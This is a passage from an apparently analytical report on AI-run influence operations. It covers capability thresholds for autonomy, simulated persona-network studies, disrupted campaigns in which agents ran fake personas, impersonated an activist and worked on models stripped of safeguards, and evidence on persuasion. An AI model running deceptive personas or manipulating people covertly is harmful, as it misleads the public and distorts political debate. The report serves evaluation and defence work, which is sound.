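| Full autonomy from a stated goal | The operator makes 12 decisions a day, and the threshold allows none | No, unless the agent can also manage without the operator |
| Removal of the labour bottleneck | Human work falls from 9,600 hours to 60, a reduction of more than 99% | Yes |
| Cost parity with a human team | The agent and its operator cost $63,360, and the human team costs $57,600 | No |

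Small changes in the assumptions could reverse the result on cost. If the agent's price fell by 10%, its version would cost $57,060 and cross the threshold. It would also cross the threshold if the government had to pay $30 an hour, because the human team would then cost $288,000 and the agent with its operator $64,800.

Whether the operation in the example meets the oversight part of Tier 2 also depends on what Anthropic means by 10% oversight. The operator's 12 decisions equal 0.4% of the 3,000 posts and replies made each day, and one hour of work is about 0.6% of the time the human team put in. The operation would easily qualify on either measure. But if the campaign requires 15 decisions a day about themes and audiences, and the agent makes three of them, the operator makes 80% of the choices that determine what the campaign is for, and the operation would not qualify.

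Removing the last operator would save only 60 hours and $360, so full autonomy would make little difference to this one campaign. It matters more when the government wants to run many. An operator who spends an hour a day on each campaign can supervise eight in a working day, whereas a fully autonomous agent would be limited by money and by how well platforms resist it.

Of the three, the labour threshold seems the most useful early warning, because it tracks the change that makes large campaigns practical. Full autonomy would better describe a higher level, much as OpenAI reserves its Critical level for attacks that a model carries out from a high-level goal. Cost parity is probably too unstable to trigger safeguards on its own, but it could help a developer judge how soon operators are likely to adopt an existing capability.

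### Why measure autonomy?

The main argument for an autonomy-based threshold is that human labour has kept influence operations small, slow and clumsy. Schroeder and colleagues point to limits on cost, pace and experimentation when people run these operations. They cite the Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter campaign, in which 1% of users saw 70% of the content and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. An AI swarm could work around the clock, test many versions of a message and spread the successful ones far faster than a human team. It could do this without any single message being unusually convincing, so a persuasiveness threshold would miss it.

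A persuasiveness test that shows each participant a single article would also miss any effect that comes from the number of voices. People often adjust their opinions to what they think others believe. If hundreds of apparently unconnected accounts agree, a reader may conclude that most people do, even if each post is forgettable. Schroeder and colleagues call this a synthetic consensus and describe it as a risk that depends partly on how platforms recommend and moderate content.

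A developer using a threshold based on autonomy also avoids a difficult judgement about content. Persuasion can be honest or beneficial, as with the chatbot that led people to question conspiracy theories. Schroeder and colleagues recommend that platforms look for inauthentic coordination because then no one has to decide what is true. The same applies to testing before release, where a tester can check whether a model maintains 600 false identities without deciding whether the fuel tax is a good idea.

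The obvious reply is that running many accounts doesn't show that an operation has any effect. Spamouflage had plenty of accounts but hardly any audience. The evidence about the Internet Research Agency may also show that an operation can employ many people, post a great deal and still change nothing. If so, more labour, or a machine that replaces it, would only produce more posts that nobody reads.

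This objection is stronger for influence operations than it would be for cyberattacks. Breaking into a hospital's computers in a realistic test is very close to the harm itself, whereas keeping 600 personas active shows only that a model can attempt to cause harm. Even a precise measure of autonomy could therefore fail OpenAI's "measurable" criterion.

But the reply goes too far if it means that only persuaded readers count. Schroeder and colleagues describe harassment campaigns in which thousands of personas send tailored abuse to a journalist or politician, who may withdraw from public life without being persuaded of anything. They also describe the pro-Kremlin Pravda network, which duplicates articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit. It seems to be aimed mainly at the automated programs that collect training data for language models. In both cases, the volume and persistence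 of the activity matter more than how convincing readers find it.

Measures of reach have a similar limitation. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the Breakout Scale suits operations that try to go viral better than those that do not depend on wide exposure. An operation aimed at a handful of officials could succeed with few views. Someone who dismisses autonomous networks because their posts get few views may be applying the wrong measure to some of them.

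A developer could try to answer the objection by requiring evidence of both autonomy and effect, as Anthropic does in Tier 2, but this evidence was hard to get for Mythos 5.1. The model performed at or near the ceiling of what the simulation could measure, so the test could no longer clearly distinguish abilities close to the threshold. The targets were also simulated users played by Claude. Anthropic concluded that it could not tell whether real people would come to trust the model, or whether a change in their beliefs would last.

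Anthropic is developing a more realistic evaluation, but this part of Tier 2 will be hard to test ethically because it concerns people who do not know they are being manipulated. A developer that waits for proof of effect could go several generations of models without knowing whether they have reached such a tier. One that relies on autonomy alone would get an answer sooner, but would have to accept restricting some models that could run only campaigns that attract no attention.

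## Can AI agents already run persona networks on their own?

AI agents can already do much of the daily work of running a persona network. In September 2026, US officials said that agents had handled all or nearly all stages of several real campaigns. The campaigns were crude, and it is unclear how often people stepped in once the agents were running.

### Simulated campaigns

The easiest stage to test is writing in character. Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, examined whether models small enough for ordinary hardware could keep up a political persona without a person checking their work. He defined eight personas by ideology, style, tone and stance, including one that was far left, aggressive and condescending and another that was far right, empathetic and analytical. Four models (Qwen3-30B, Gemma 3 27B, Mistral Small 3.2 and Gemini Nano) answered as each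 persona in 180 discussions from Change My View, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions.

Each model did this twice. The first time, it replied to the opening post. The second time, it also saw the comment that the original poster had found most convincing, and had to answer it. This produced 11,520 replies. Qwen3-30B then scored them all, in 115,200 judgements, mainly on how well they matched the persona's style, tone and politics.

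The persona explained more of the behaviour than the choice of model did. When the models had to answer a counter-argument, they stuck more firmly to their ideology and wrote extreme content more often. An agent left alone to argue with strangers might therefore become more extreme than its operator intended. Olejnik thought the personas' unusual consistency could help defenders recognise them.

Olejnik concluded that influence operations "can now be executed end-to-end on commodity hardware". The experiment supports only the narrower claim that small models can write political replies and grade them without human help. No model opened an account, posted anything or had to remember what its persona had said in an earlier discussion. No human rated the replies, so the scores don't measure whether they would have fooled or persuaded anyone. The judge was also one of the four models being judged.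 When Olejnik repeated the scoring with the judge's randomness turned off, the scores changed by at most 0.06 on a five-point scale, so the judge was consistent, but its scores could still be wrong.

Coordination is a separate problem. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents would coordinate on their own. The study placed 50 agents on a simulated platform similar to Twitter. Ten campaigned for a political candidate and tried to spread a hashtag that only they knew at the start. The other 40 played ordinary users, with profiles based on real Twitter users from the 2020 US election. Half of these users shared the campaign's politics and half opposed them.

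The researchers varied what the ten campaigners knew:

- In the simplest version, the agents knew the goal but not who else was working towards it.
- In the second version, they also knew who their teammates were.
- In the most elaborate version, they met in a private channel every five rounds, reviewed how their posts had performed and proposed strategies. Another agent combined the proposals into a ranked list of five.

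The researchers ran each version three times, with 50 rounds per run. No person chose the agents' actions or told them how to coordinate during any run.

The more the agents knew, the more closely they worked together. They interacted more with one another, shared the same posts closer together in time and settled on more similar messages, and the hashtag spread sooner. But agents that only knew who their teammates were coordinated almost as well as agents that met privately to deliberate and vote.

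Coordination may therefore need less human planning than older campaigns suggest, at least if the operator doesn't mind being caught. Investigators look for similar wording and synchronised sharing, whereas an AI swarm as Schroeder and colleagues define it would vary its tone and content. Ten accounts is also a very small network. In a network of several hundred, agents might lose track of each other, or might coordinate in ways that ten cannot.

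*IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) simulates campaigns on a much larger scale, with up to 100,000 agents, though that total includes the simulated public as well as the persona network. The campaigns pass through ten phases, from reconnaissance to evaluation. Operator agents use public accounts to post, comment and follow others. A software manager, which has no public account, receives progress summaries and sends the operators instructions.

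The researchers measure a campaign's effect by comparing a run that includes the operators with a matching run that leaves them out. Each simulated citizen has a number for each attitude under study, such as trust in a source. When a citizen encounters a relevant post, a model assesses the post, and a fixed rule determines whether and by how much the number changes. The researchers call the difference between the two runs "directional lift". In a hypothetical example, if average trust in a source rose by 0.3 points with the campaign and 0.1 without it, the lift would be 0.2.

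The system ran campaigns through their phases at this scale and recorded shifts in the simulated citizens' attitudes. Olejnik and colleagues state that these shifts do not estimate real-world persuasion. Before the run begins, the researchers choose the rule that changes a citizen's attitude, so the shifts could hardly provide such an estimate.

Their results are also limited as evidence of autonomy, because the agents carry out a campaign structure that people designed. The software checks every action an agent proposes and starts the next phase when preset conditions are met. The simulation does not show that a model could have designed this structure itself. A real operator could also write a plan once and reuse it in many campaigns, so a developer testing for dangerous capabilities should probably give the model such software, as OpenAI does in its existing tests.

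### The missing platform and the missing public

A simulated platform removes fake accounts only if its designers program it to, and only by methods they thought of. Real platforms change their defences, and their staff receive tips from other companies. The simulated users are language models too, and may react to another model's writing in ways that people would not. A real person can grow suspicious of an account over several months, or ring a friend who is supposed to know its owner.

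Anthropic's own test comes closer to real conditions, and its conclusion was more cautious than Olejnik's in 2025. *Agentic Influence Campaigns* summarises the results for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to selected organisations in April 2026. The model outperformed its predecessors but still needed substantial human direction for most operational steps. It could not effectively manage personas and networks alone, deliver content in a coordinated way or deceive people individually at scale. External evaluators agreed.

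Mythos Preview was far more capable than the models Olejnik used a year earlier. The results differ because he tested whether a model could stay in character, while Anthropic tested whether it could also run the rest of the operation. Limits that held in spring 2026 may no longer apply to the strongest models, since Mythos 5.1 later scored within the Tier 2 range.

### Operations that people directed

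Claims about autonomy in real operations are partly inference, because outsiders rarely see the whole operation. An AI company can read the prompts but usually cannot track the material once the operators publish it. Social media companies can see the accounts, but may not know whether a person, a simple script or an agent is running them.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In several of them, Claude did little more than write or edit text quickly. A Kenyan operator supplied the topics, talking points and hashtags, and Claude turned them into batches of 50 posts meant to look like spontaneous public opinion. In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator used Claude to work pro-Russian messages into material for a local radio station. People also made the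 main decisions in "Dark Clark" and "Bogus Bylines", the Russian and Iranian operations that OpenAI disclosed on 8 October 2026.

The operators of another network, which Anthropic linked to the exiled opposition group People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK), gave the model more freedom. They shared an AI agent that kept instructions in long-term memory and could produce content without a person directing each session. They had it study about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, then used it to hold live political conversations with his contacts under his name. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise they were dealing with an AI-assisted account.

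Yet this was also one of the most bureaucratic operations of the nine. A committee approved material, and staff passed it from correctors to managers. Anthropic thought the group's leadership probably set the tasks but could not verify how much control the leadership had. The agent had considerable autonomy in producing and delivering messages but very little in deciding what the organisation would say. It would be hard to describe both levels of autonomy with a single figure for "human oversight", such as the 10% in Anthropic's Tier 2.

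Similarly, one person used an AI persona called "Deadshot" to run an operation that Anthropic attributed with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates. In hundreds of sessions, the persona received the same standing mission of dismantling the Muslim Brotherhood worldwide. The operator also managed about 300 fake influencer accounts, copied the identity of a Swiss organisation to create a front group, and prepared testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council. One person could thus manage five lines of activity at once, but that person still chose the targets and kept the operation going.

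Autonomy is also a poor guide to how serious an operation is. In the hacking section of its report, Anthropic notes that a human directed every step of several of the worst break-ins. Among the influence cases, the widest real audiences were those of state media, where professional editors were already in charge.

### Operations that ran largely on software

Some operators used a model to build the tools for a campaign. Anthropic linked one election-manipulation platform, aimed mainly at Malaysia, to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, an Istanbul technology company that sold access to it. The developers used Claude to build a system that managed about 1,000 fake accounts on X and sorted voters across all 222 parliamentary constituencies. Users could set how many artificial views a target should receive, and one request in support of the sitting prime minister was for a million.

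The platform covered most stages of an influence operation, but much of its autonomy may have come from conventional software. A program that can manage accounts and publish on a schedule may need a language model only to write new text. Investigators could easily credit the model with decisions that simple code made.

LKM Company, a French digital advertising agency, produced fake news in a similar way. Its network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on roughly 70 websites, and more than 300 X accounts promoted them. LKM used Claude to write new stories and to rewrite real ones with a political slant suited to each audience. The automation was obvious on 11 September 2025, when the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other.

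A smaller operation in rural Bangladesh needed even less human attention. A single person used 29 Claude accounts and a custom program that requested fabricated news in fixed batches of 15 headlines, three detailed stories and 15 image descriptions. The program produced at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories favouring the Awami League, the party that lost power in 2024. The material was turned into videos, which a second program scheduled on YouTube well in advance. Anthropic describes the operation as running "semi-autonomously with minimal human oversight".

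The Bangladeshi system could run for weeks with very few human decisions, mainly because its task required so few. It repeated one procedure and published on a schedule. Nothing in Anthropic's description suggests that it maintained a set of personas, answered critics or changed course when a story failed. It would seem autonomous on a crude measure of human involvement, though it would score poorly on most of the properties that define an AI swarm.

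An earlier commercial service let a model make more decisions. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes an unnamed operator who ran more than 100 accounts on X and Facebook for paying clients in several countries. Each account had a persona with its own political alignment. Claude wrote replies in the appropriate language and decided whether each persona should like, share, comment on or ignore someone else's post, based on the clients' political objectives.

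In this real persona network, a model made the moment-to-moment decisions more than a year before the campaigns of September 2026 came to light. The network interacted with tens of thousands of authentic accounts, though that figure doesn't measure how many people answered or cared. None of its content went viral. The operator seemed to prefer sustained contact and fairly moderate political messages to bursts of attention.

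Anthropic called the arrangement semi-autonomous. The operator had created the personas and prepared separate sets of narratives for different clients, so the model was choosing tactics within a strategy people had set. Anthropic did not confirm who the clients were, although the narratives resembled those of state-affiliated campaigns. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) reported that leaked documents from the same year suggested the Chinese company GoLaxy was also using generative AI to build influence operations in Taiwan and Hong Kong. How autonomous those operations were is unknown.

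### The campaigns reported in September 2026

On 18 September 2026 The New York Times reported that state-backed groups in China and Iran, and two private firms in Israel, had used AI agents built on Chinese open-weight models to run thousands of fake accounts. According to The Jerusalem Post's summary of the investigation the next day, hundreds of agents opened accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok, filled them with posts about politics and current events, and coordinated their messages. US intelligence agencies and cybersecurity experts traced the campaigns to the groups and firms.

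US officials considered this one of the first times that agents built on Chinese models had handled every stage of an influence campaign. The qualification about Chinese models matters because Claude was already directing personas in 2025. This time, agents took over more stages and ran on models that no developer could switch off. אדלסון (2026) reported in *מטריד ומסוכן במיוחד*, for the Israeli news site Ynet, that the operators had also removed the models' built-in safeguards.

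News outlets differ on how automated the campaigns were. The Jerusalem Post reports that agents handled "every stage". The Express Tribune's *Iran, China used AI agents in novel influence campaigns* (2026), a report by the Anadolu news agency, says they handled "nearly the entire process". אדלסון calls the campaigns completely autonomous in one sentence and nearly free of human involvement in another. These differences are small, but they could decide whether the campaigns meet a threshold that requires an agent to work without human direction.

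The Iranian campaign is the best-described state campaign. Its agents posed as ordinary Americans living in major cities, posted popular memes, tagged journalists and politicians, and promoted criticism of the Republican Party. The accounts were active in the first half of 2026 and attracted nearly 80,000 followers, according to The Express Tribune. Some followers may be fake accounts, and following an account takes little commitment, so the number is at most evidence that some real people were willing to follow the personas.

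The campaigns were also "relatively crude", which may help explain how they were possible. Anthropic had found that Mythos Preview, probably a stronger model than any the operators had, could not effectively manage a persona network alone. But Anthropic was testing against a standard for how well a campaign should work. A government that accepts clumsy posts and regularly losing accounts can use a much weaker agent. People may also have helped the Iranian and Chinese agents more than the reports suggest.

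IntelEye, a Tel Aviv company founded by former employees of the spyware maker NSO Group, used the Chinese model DeepSeek to run about 1,000 accounts that joined discussions about Israel's upcoming elections. Maor Sellek, a co-founder, told The New York Times that this was defensive research into how people could misuse models with weak safeguards, and that "IntelEye does not operate influence campaigns."

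The accounts published content both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. That may fit an experiment better than a campaign for one candidate, but it is not conclusive, because the Internet Research Agency also posed as people on opposing sides of American politics. Whatever the purpose, IntelEye's agents took part in a real political discussion with people who had not agreed to be in a study.

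Sellek's account is more useful on autonomy than on motive. Sellek, an executive with first-hand knowledge, says that IntelEye bought 10,000 accounts and handed control to autonomous agents, but that only about 1,000 of the accounts worked. The agents commented on posts to increase engagement and were not very successful. By his account, IntelEye bought the accounts, so the agents did not carry out the whole operation from the start.

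In August, a month before the investigation appeared, Meta reported that AI had become part of systems able to "produce, adapt, and distribute content with minimal human intervention". The Jerusalem Post notes that Meta called this a "technically significant development". Meta can observe behaviour on Facebook and Instagram that outside researchers cannot, so its statement is good evidence that highly automated operations exist. It is unclear whether Meta meant these particular campaigns.

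Kyle Crichton, who studies AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, expected agent-led campaigns to become more common. He said agents offer scale and can "blend in and look more like a human user". According to אדלסון, officials in Washington worried most that operators would use the technology widely to sway Americans before the midterm elections in November.

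It is hard to tell whether any of these campaigns would have crossed the autonomy thresholds sketched earlier. The Iranian accounts seem to have lasted longer than the 30 days in the full-autonomy threshold, but they would not meet it if staff regularly corrected the agents. The labour-based threshold is a likelier match, since a few hundred agents were running thousands of accounts. Checking it would require knowing how many people supervised the agents and for how many hours. An investigator could count human interventions from the operators' logs, but posts and account records give only indirect evidence of them.

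### The cases compared

The table is ordered roughly from least to most autonomous. The order is a matter of judgement, because an agent may choose its own replies while people still approve the operation's message.

| Case | Who set the goal | Who approved the content | What agents or software did alone | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenyan political posts, disclosed 2026 | An operator, perhaps for a client | The operator supplied the messages; any later checks are unknown | Claude turned them into batches of 50 posts | Who, if anyone, paid for the work |
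| MEK-aligned network, disclosed 2026 | The organisers, probably with central direction | A committee and several reviewers | Produced material from stored instructions and took part in chats as a real activist | How closely people supervised the live chats |
| Malaysian election platform, disclosed 2026 | The company and its customers | Unknown | Software managed about 1,000 accounts and rewrote news | How much of the daily work people did |
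| Bangladeshi fake news, disclosed 2026 | One operator | Apparently little checking of individual items | Produced stories in batches and scheduled videos | Which channels published most of the material |
| Commercial service using Claude, disclosed 2025 | Paying clients | Unknown | Decided when more than 100 personas should like, share, comment or stay silent, and wrote their replies | Who the clients were and how often the operator intervened |
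| IntelEye accounts, reported 2026 | IntelEye, which says it was doing research | Unknown; the company says agents had control | Commented from about 1,000 accounts that the company had bought | Whether the purpose was research, and how people supervised the agents |
| Iranian campaign, reported 2026 | A state-backed group | Unknown | Nearly every stage, including opening accounts, posting and coordinating | How often people intervened, and how many followers were real |
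| Chinese campaign, reported 2026 | A state-backed group | Unknown | Nearly every stage, according to US officials | How often people intervened, and how well the agents coped without them |

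## How much do influence operations change beliefs and behaviour?

Researchers have found little sign that real influence operations change what many people believe or do. In experiments, a conversation with an AI model often moves political opinions by about ten points on a 100-point scale, but researchers pay the participants to have these conversations. Very few studies have tested whether a crowd of fake accounts has an effect that a single message lacks.

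Reach, the number of people who see the material, is separate from changes in attitudes or behaviour. A post can reach a million people without convincing any of them. People can also change their behaviour, for example by signing a petition or staying at home on election day, without changing their minds.

### The Breakout Scale

Investigators who uncover an influence operation can usually see where its posts went, but they seldom know what the operators wanted to achieve. Ben Nimmo designed the Breakout Scale in 2020 to let investigators compare operations using only what they can observe. Brookings' *The Breakout Scale* sorts operations into six categories by how many platforms and communities the material reaches and who takes it up outside social media.

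| Category | What puts an operation there | AI-assisted operations, as OpenAI rated them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It spreads within one community on one platform | The first five operations OpenAI exposed were all in this category or the next |
| 2 | It spreads in one community on several platforms, or in several communities on one platform | The comments posted by "Bogus Bylines", the Iranian operation |
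| 3 | It reaches several communities on several platforms | The International Burke Institute, at the lower end |
| 4 | Mainstream media amplify it | The articles placed by "Bogus Bylines" |
| 5 | Celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people amplify it | "Dark Clark", the Russian operation |
| 6 | It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence | None by October 2026 |

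The ratings have risen since 2024, but this is weak evidence of a trend, because OpenAI chooses which cases to publish and only two operations received the highest ratings. Both were rated that highly because an editor or politician with an audience reacted to them.

The Burke Institute was less successful. Most of its posts drew few views, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, although there were some signs that they had reached real people. Its operators also tried to place fabricated papers by invented authors on genuine academic hosting sites, an activity that a measure of spread can miss.

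The scale also doesn't measure belief. If a politician repeats a false story, the operation can reach Category 5 whether or not voters believe it. Category 6 comes closest to measuring behaviour, but it includes operations that call for violence, even if nobody responds. A school that holds an event because of a forged email has arguably taken "concrete action", but OpenAI put that case in Category 5.

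### How far a conversation moves opinions

Experiments can measure belief directly. The largest is reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*. Across three studies, 76,977 British adults discussed a political issue with one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them of a position. They rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

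The average effect was a 9.4-point shift in the average rating, which doesn't mean that 9.4% of people changed sides. Some would have gone from mild to firm agreement, or become slightly less hostile. The most persuasive model, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, moved opinions by almost 12 points.

The researchers also tested what makes a model more persuasive:

| Change | Extra effect, in points |
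|---|---|
| Replacing the August 2024 version of GPT-4o with the March 2025 version | 3.5 |
| Having open-weight models choose the reply that another model predicted would persuade most | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, compared with a basic instruction to persuade | 2.3 |
| Using ten times as much computing power to train the model | 1.6 |
| Adapting the arguments to the individual | 0.4 |

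The small effect of personal targeting is surprising, given the public concern about it. Models were most persuasive when they filled a conversation with checkable claims, whether or not the claims were true. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points, or 26.5 points among people who disagreed at the start. In these conditions, about 30% of the models' claims were inaccurate. But telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, so the errors were probably a side effect of producing so many claims.

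The second row of the table matters most for covert operations because it shows that an operator doesn't need a leading developer's model to get most of the persuasive effect seen in these experiments. With the selection method, a small open-weight model that can run on a laptop rose from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with a much larger commercial model.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with elite debaters, professional canvassers and ordinary people in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The debaters, who included four world champions, moved opinions by 8.3 points after researching the issues in advance. AI moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, 5.9 points more than the canvassers and 8.2 points more than ordinary people.

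The models' advantage seemed to come from how much they wrote. Their replies averaged about 294 words and took under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in a minute and a half. When the researchers made the models write at roughly human length and speed, they did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

A model running a fake account faces much the same restriction, since an ordinary person doesn't answer a stranger with 300 words of statistics in under a second. To stay hidden, it would have to give up its main advantage, the ability to produce so much information so quickly. But it could still match a very good human debater and hold thousands of conversations at once.

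Pretending to be human may also make an AI less persuasive. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which everyone talked to a language model but some people thought their partner was human. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and were more open to its view, apparently because they saw no point in trying to change a machine's mind. One of the topics was whether to exercise in the morning or the evening, so the result may not hold for politics. If it does, a fake citizen would meet more resistance than an openly AI chatbot making the same case.

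### How long the effect lasts

In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. For the comparison with experts, Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 of the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. Among them, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

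About 14% of the AI's original effect therefore remained. That is a lot for a single conversation of roughly 14 minutes, and it suggests that participants had not just been telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. But an operator trying to influence an election would need to reach people shortly before the vote, or keep reaching them. The follow-up does not show whether the effects of repeated conversations would add up.

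### Opinions and actions

Persuading someone to act seems to work differently. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models ask people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and child poverty. The two experiments involved 14,779 British adults. Talking to the model raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

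The versions of the model that changed opinions most did not get the most signatures. Supplying facts was among the best ways to change opinions but the least effective of eight strategies for getting people to sign. The experiments compared only 15 conditions in one case and eight in the other, so they could have missed a moderate link between attitudes and actions. Still, the results make it risky to infer a change in actions from a change in attitudes, or the reverse.

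The effect on actions was concentrated among people who already supported the cause, and the effect on attitudes among those who did not. Some influence operators mainly want to stir up people who already agree with them, so a test of changed opinions would miss much of what these operators are trying to do.

However, signing a petition and giving away part of a £1 bonus are both easy. In the comparison with experts, AI raised more money for Save the Children than professional fundraisers did. When the researchers offered participants a new bonus about four and a half months later, they found no remaining effect on donations.

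### Paid conversations and passing posts

All of these experiments guarantee participants' attention, which an influence operation has to win. Participants agree to take part, receive a topic and spend several minutes replying to arguments about it. A person scrolling through a social media feed may look at a fake account's post for a second or two, or not at all, which is too little time to take in an argument, let alone answer it.

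In the 2025 experiments, some participants only read a 200-word message written by a model. Conversations were more persuasive than these messages, by 41% with GPT-4o and 52% with GPT-4.5, which implies that the messages moved opinions by about 7 points. One-way text can evidently persuade people who read it to the end, but operators will find it harder to get people to read that far.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people choose their own topics. They built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters from three US states to use it. After four weeks, they secretly instructed the chatbot to argue against some users' views on universal basic income, but only when the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Other participants used an unmodified chatbot for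 the same eight weeks. Some of them then had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's opinions vary. A single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a hypothetical ballot question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, the open conversation shifted the vote by 21 percentage points, while the hidden campaign shifted it by 1 point, too little to distinguish from zero.

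Part of the reason was that the chatbot had few chances to bring up basic income. It did so in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never encountered the subject, even though the researchers had added an economics story to everyone's news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page.

Exposure doesn't explain the whole difference, though. Among people who received an argument, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The chatbot wrote a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Even these short remarks led users to rate the chatbot as more biased and made them less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

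A fake account is in most ways worse placed to persuade people than this chatbot. It appears in a crowded feed to people who don't know it, while the chatbot had its users' attention and some of their trust. But the account can enter existing political arguments instead of waiting for an opening, and other accounts can join in. The experiment is therefore more useful as evidence that passing remarks persuade less than paid conversations than as a measure of what a persona network can do.

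### Exposure to real operations

In the best-known study of a real operation, published in 2023, Eady and colleagues examined the Internet Research Agency's activity on Twitter in 2016. They surveyed about 1,500 American Twitter users at several points in the election campaign and matched their answers with the Russian posts that could have appeared in their feeds.

Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between seeing the Russian posts and later changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting. Exposure was concentrated among a few users. People who strongly identified as Republicans saw the most, and many of them presumably already opposed Hillary Clinton. Posts from news organisations and American politicians far outnumbered the Russian ones.

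The study could not rule out that the operation had some effect. It covered one platform, and it did not examine the Russian theft and leaking of Democratic Party emails, which received far more news coverage. A post that appeared in a feed may also have gone unread. A study of this size would probably miss a very small effect. Velez and colleagues, who had final answers from 2,566 people and knew exactly what they had assigned to each person, could only just detect an effect of 0.034 standard deviations.

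Studies of AI in real campaigns have mostly examined output. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, followed a propaganda site with ties to Russia before and after it began to use generative AI. The site published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and in a survey experiment the later articles were about as persuasive as the earlier ones. But participants read the articles because the researchers asked them to, so the experiment didn't measure how many of its actual readers the site influenced.

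### Was content ever the bottleneck?

Sceptics argue that a shortage of misinformation wasn't what limited its influence. Misinformation was already cheap to produce before generative AI, and much of it went unnoticed. People who wanted a false story to support their politics could easily find one. The details of any one story also matter less than the broader narrative it supports, so better-written or more numerous stories add little for these readers. On this view, generative AI mostly produces more misinformation that few people will see.

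The total effect of a message depends on how many people see it and how much it moves each of them. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* (Tappin, 2025) argues that the number of people matters more. In the 2025 experiments, the most persuasive combination that Hackenburg and colleagues could estimate was about 1.7 times as effective as the average one, while the most viewed of the Russian tweets that Nimmo's team traced had about 2,700 times as many views as the least viewed. An operator would therefore usually gain more from an account with more followers than from a better writer.

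Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, expect AI to reinforce existing habits more than it changes them. They argue that most people will go on consuming little political news, and that durable changes in public opinion will remain difficult to achieve at scale. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if the laboratory results held outside the laboratory, someone should have seen the effects by now, because every political campaign and intelligence agency can use models that beat expert persuaders.

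That argument is suggestive, but covert operators don't publish their successes, and few researchers have the data to detect a shift of a point or two. DiResta, in her October 2026 review for Lawfare, a legal and security publication, is more cautious and leaves the effect on public opinion open. Her caution fits the evidence well, because studies have shown the gain in production, but those on opinion mostly cover settings where someone has already secured the audience.

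The sceptical case also applies more strongly to better writing than to greater autonomy. An agent that runs accounts for months could use that time to build an audience, which sceptics consider scarce. So far there is little sign that agents are good at this. IntelEye's agents drew little engagement, and nobody has established how many of the Iranian network's followers were real.

### The effect of apparent consensus

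Supporters of an autonomy-based threshold also reply that experiments with one message or one chatbot can't detect the effect of what Schroeder and colleagues call a synthetic consensus. There is little direct evidence of such an effect.

Lee and Lee (2026), in *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, put 127 people from Britain and the United States into group chats with three AI agents for four rounds of discussion. Each person discussed one factual claim and one question of values. In one version, all three agents disagreed with the participant throughout. In another, only one did. In the last, one agent disagreed at first and the other two later agreed with it.

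On factual claims, a united group of agents changed opinions fastest and most, and a lone dissenter changed them least. When the agents came to agree one by one, participants' confidence rose later but stayed high, as if they took the growing agreement as new evidence. On questions of values, the differences were smaller and less consistent. An influence operation might therefore be more effective with "everyone here knows the factory is closing" than with "everyone here opposes the tax".

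However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the number of agents. Three opposing agents also make more arguments than one, and the work of Hackenburg and colleagues suggests that making more arguments is itself more persuasive. Lee and Lee's main measure also counted movement in either direction, so some of the change may have been away from the agents' position.

When the agents sounded repetitive or scripted, participants often suspected coordinated pressure and held their original view more firmly. A crude network could provoke the same reaction, but one with varied and consistent personas might avoid it. Operators therefore have a reason to want more capable agents even if each post is no more persuasive than before.

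There is also little evidence yet that the effect of repetition builds up slowly over time. Velez and colleagues asked participants about basic income every week and found no clear growth in the chatbot's effect over the eight weeks. But participants heard from only one chatbot, usually only a few times, so the experiment did not test the effect of many apparently separate people repeating the same thing.

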